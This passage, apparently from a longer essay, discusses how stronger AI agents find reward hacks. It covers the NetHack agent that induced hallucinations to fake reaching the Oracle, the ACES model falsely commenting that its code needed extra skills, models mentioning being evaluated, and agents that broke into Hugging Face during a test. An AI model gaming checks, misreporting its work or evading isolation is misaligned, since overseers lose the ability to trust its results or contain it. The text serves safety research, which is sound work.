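The five failures weren't equally serious. In the epidemic simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it included a political penalty for restricting people before there were clear signs of infection. In the diabetes simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which lowered their true reward because that reward was based on the cost of treatment. A patient who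 could afford the insulin might well have preferred the larger agent.

Making agents stronger did not always lower the true reward. In one version of *Riverraid*, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some found a bug that held the plane still while the game continued. With the other *Riverraid* proxy, a larger network did not lower the true reward but longer training eventually did, so a proxy that still works after one kind of increase in ability may fail after another.

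Pan and colleagues also tested whether a weaker agent could help expose bad behaviour in a stronger one. Their detectors measured how much each new agent's actions differed from those of a small or medium-sized agent whose behaviour they trusted. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks, so a designer facing a new failure would not know in advance which to use. In the epidemic task, one scored 88 percent and another 45 percent.

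The sudden changes are compatible with the smooth curves for language models. The car has essentially two strategies, to merge or to wait, so a small change in ability can switch it from one to the other. A chatbot's average score covers many different prompts. If the chatbot starts using a different exploit on each prompt at a different point in training, the average could fall smoothly even though each change is abrupt. A designer could then forecast the average fairly well without being able to forecast any of the exploits. Neither study tested this possible explanation. Pan and colleagues trained a limited number of agents for each task, so some changes might have looked more gradual if they had tested more sizes in between.

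### The NetHack hallucination

An agent playing the dungeon game *NetHack* found an exploit that earlier algorithms had missed. One standard task in the game is to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reports that no earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. The agent received a reward only for reaching the Oracle, and an untrained agent almost never survived long enough to get there.

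The team therefore added a second reward based on a language model's general knowledge. *NetHack* displays short messages such as "The door opens." Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested better play. A smaller network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the extra reward. The *CoastRunners* boat had earned reward by hitting the same targets repeatedly. To guard against a similar exploit, the team reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game.

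According to the 2023 paper, the agent completed the task in about 30 percent of games when it had both rewards. Dharna and colleagues, who cite a 2024 version, give the figure as 40 percent. When the researchers watched the agent play, they saw that it almost never left the first level.

The agent had found a way to complete the task without making the journey. It first had to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, one of the game's hundreds of kinds of monster. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which caused hallucinations. To a hallucinating player, monsters look like characters from other parts of the game, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent then approached another monster and did not attack it, even if it attacked first. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The task's software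 checked only whether a character next to the player looked like the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this exploit. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that the extra reward had made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. That is plausible, because the exploit required surviving for thousands of turns. Weaker agents could have played for a long time without revealing the flaw in the check. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of reward hacks, because a more capable search may find ones that earlier methods missed.

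Whether the agent found the exploit depended on wording as well as ability. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 with little change in meaning, the resulting agent went down through the dungeon to look for the Oracle, as intended. The new wording changed Llama 2's preferences, which changed the extra reward and therefore the strategy the agent learned. To predict the exploit, a designer would have had to know about this sensitivity as well as the flaw in the check.

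Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition", because the agent misbehaved only when they combined two rewards that had each seemed to work properly alone. Once they knew about the exploit, they could test a simple patch, which counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Their method still performed well on this version of the task, though less well than before.

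### The case for relying on iteration

In the 2013 conversation with MIRI, Karnofsky expected designers to learn a great deal by testing AI systems, and LeCun later said that designers could correct an objective after seeing a system misbehave. Advocates of this approach, often called iteration, can argue that failures will show up early, in systems too weak to do much damage, and that each repair will make the next system safer. Most of the cases so far fit this pattern, since a simulated creature can fall over without harming anyone.

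Dharna and colleagues describe another such case, in a system called ACES. One language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, to collect puzzles for every combination of skills. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that falsely described its code as requiring extra skills. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, so the collection looked far more varied than it was. The researchers fixed the problem by showing the second model only the code.

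Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula allows a rough estimate of how much iteration might help. Suppose a developer divides the training into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh human feedback before each one. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances $d$ add up from round to round, the final score is

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the score in a single round peaks at 1.36, at a distance of 2.72. Optimizing against the same reward model to twice that distance would reduce the score to 0.83. If the developer instead collected new feedback halfway, the score would be 2.72, twice the original peak.

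Gao and colleagues expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds, and they did not test it. The calculation also assumes that people can recognise a bad answer. New feedback would not have helped with the robotic claw while the evaluators were still looking from the same angle. Assuming that $b$ stays the same also rules out the worse kind of exploit that critics of iteration expect later rounds to expose.

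### The case against relying on iteration

In the same 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky argued that good behaviour in thousands of trials is weak evidence of how a system will behave in a situation unlike any of them. A stronger system may create such a situation because it can do things its predecessors could not. Pan and colleagues conclude more narrowly that "trend extrapolation alone is not enough" to keep machine-learning systems safe, and they advise researchers to expect further surprises.

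Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers who found these sudden changes, had considered Yudkowsky's example of the smile-maximising AI implausible in 2013. The experiments show that a designer can be wrong to assume that a reward which worked for weaker agents will work for stronger ones. They don't show that Yudkowsky's example was right, because the researchers trained a separate agent at each size, whereas he described a single system that behaved well until it gained a new option.

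An advocate of iteration could reply that the traffic and *NetHack* exploits show iteration working. In both cases researchers ran a stronger agent, watched what it did and identified the problem, and nobody was hurt. The surprise would matter much more if the first failure of a new kind were too serious to repair. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed more about whether the early mistakes would be small than about whether people can learn from mistakes.

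Even if few exploits cause irreparable damage, the risk can add up over several systems. Suppose a developer builds ten systems, each with a 20 percent chance of finding a new exploit. If every exploit is repairable, the developer can expect to make about two repairs. If one exploit in 20 causes irreparable damage, each system has a 1 percent chance of causing it, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 10 percent. Skill at repairing the other exploits doesn't reduce that figure. Testing in isolation might, but only if the isolation works, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

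A system may also behave differently when people test it. The digital organisms in Charles Ofria's experiment did so without any understanding of the test. Language models may be able to recognise a test, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models sometimes mentioned being evaluated. A model that mentions the evaluation hasn't necessarily changed its behaviour because of it, but a developer can't assume that the model will behave the same way in ordinary use.

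Developers could respond by monitoring systems in use, as Ofria did when he tracked replication rates in the main population instead of relying on a separate test. This makes evasion harder, but developers learn about some failures only after they have begun to affect people. Monitoring therefore works best when failures build up slowly or are easy to reverse.

Tests for weaker systems can also miss exploits that require stronger abilities. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that didn't require strong abilities so that they could compare a wide range of models. They acknowledge that their tests may therefore miss more complex exploits by the most capable models. A developer who reuses an old set of tests could see fewer known exploits while new ones go unrecorded.

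Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, make a similar point about open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing new things without a fixed objective. They argue that a safety test becomes outdated as such a system changes. They use a definition that has two conditions. Let $\ell(t, s)$ be the expected error of an observer who has watched the system until time $t$ and then predicts what it will produce at a later time $s$. The output is novel if, for any times $t < t'$, there is a still later time $t^*$ with

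$$\ell(t, t^*) > \ell(t, t'),$$

so an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict. It is learnable if, whenever $t < t' < t^*$,

$$\ell(t', t^*) < \ell(t, t^*),$$

so an observer who has watched for longer makes better predictions.

A series of increasingly capable AI systems could have both properties. Experience would then improve designers' predictions, but no fixed amount of it would be enough to prevent further surprises. The definition shows that this is possible, but Sheth and colleagues don't show that it is true of ordinary AI development, and they distinguish open-ended systems from those trained on a fixed reward. The definition also doesn't specify how large the surprises are, which is what matters for safety.

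### Repairing known failures in 2026

Recent evidence suggests that developers may soon be able to repair known failures much faster. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems look for training methods and data that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a language model, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Public benchmarks already measured these failures, so the automated researchers could try an idea, check the scores and try another.

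The automated researchers' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the model's general ability. The improvements carried over to a benchmark they had not optimised for, to tests with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had worked on. Starting from human researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

This supports part of the case for iteration, because the number of experienced researchers may limit progress less if AI systems can do the repairs. The results on larger models are also direct evidence that some lessons transfer to stronger systems, although a factor of 4.7 is small compared with the range of sizes in Pan and colleagues' experiments. A method that worked across a 4.7-fold increase could still fail at a threshold beyond it.

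The benchmarks are also proxies for the behaviour, and an automated researcher that tries many training methods and keeps the best-scoring one is carrying out a search, so the winning method might improve the score more than the behaviour. The separate benchmark and the longer conversations are a sensible check, though they can't rule out a flaw that all the tests share. A method that exploited a quirk of one test would probably do less well on the others.

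People already knew to measure jailbreak resistance and the absence of sycophancy. In the *NetHack* task, by contrast, nobody had a benchmark for hallucinated Oracles until an agent found such an Oracle. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to "well-characterized failures", which matters because fixing a known failure is not evidence that anyone can foresee an unknown one. Researchers fixing a known failure start with a description of the problem and a way to tell whether they have solved it. To test foresight, they would have to predict how a stronger model will fail before anyone has trained it.
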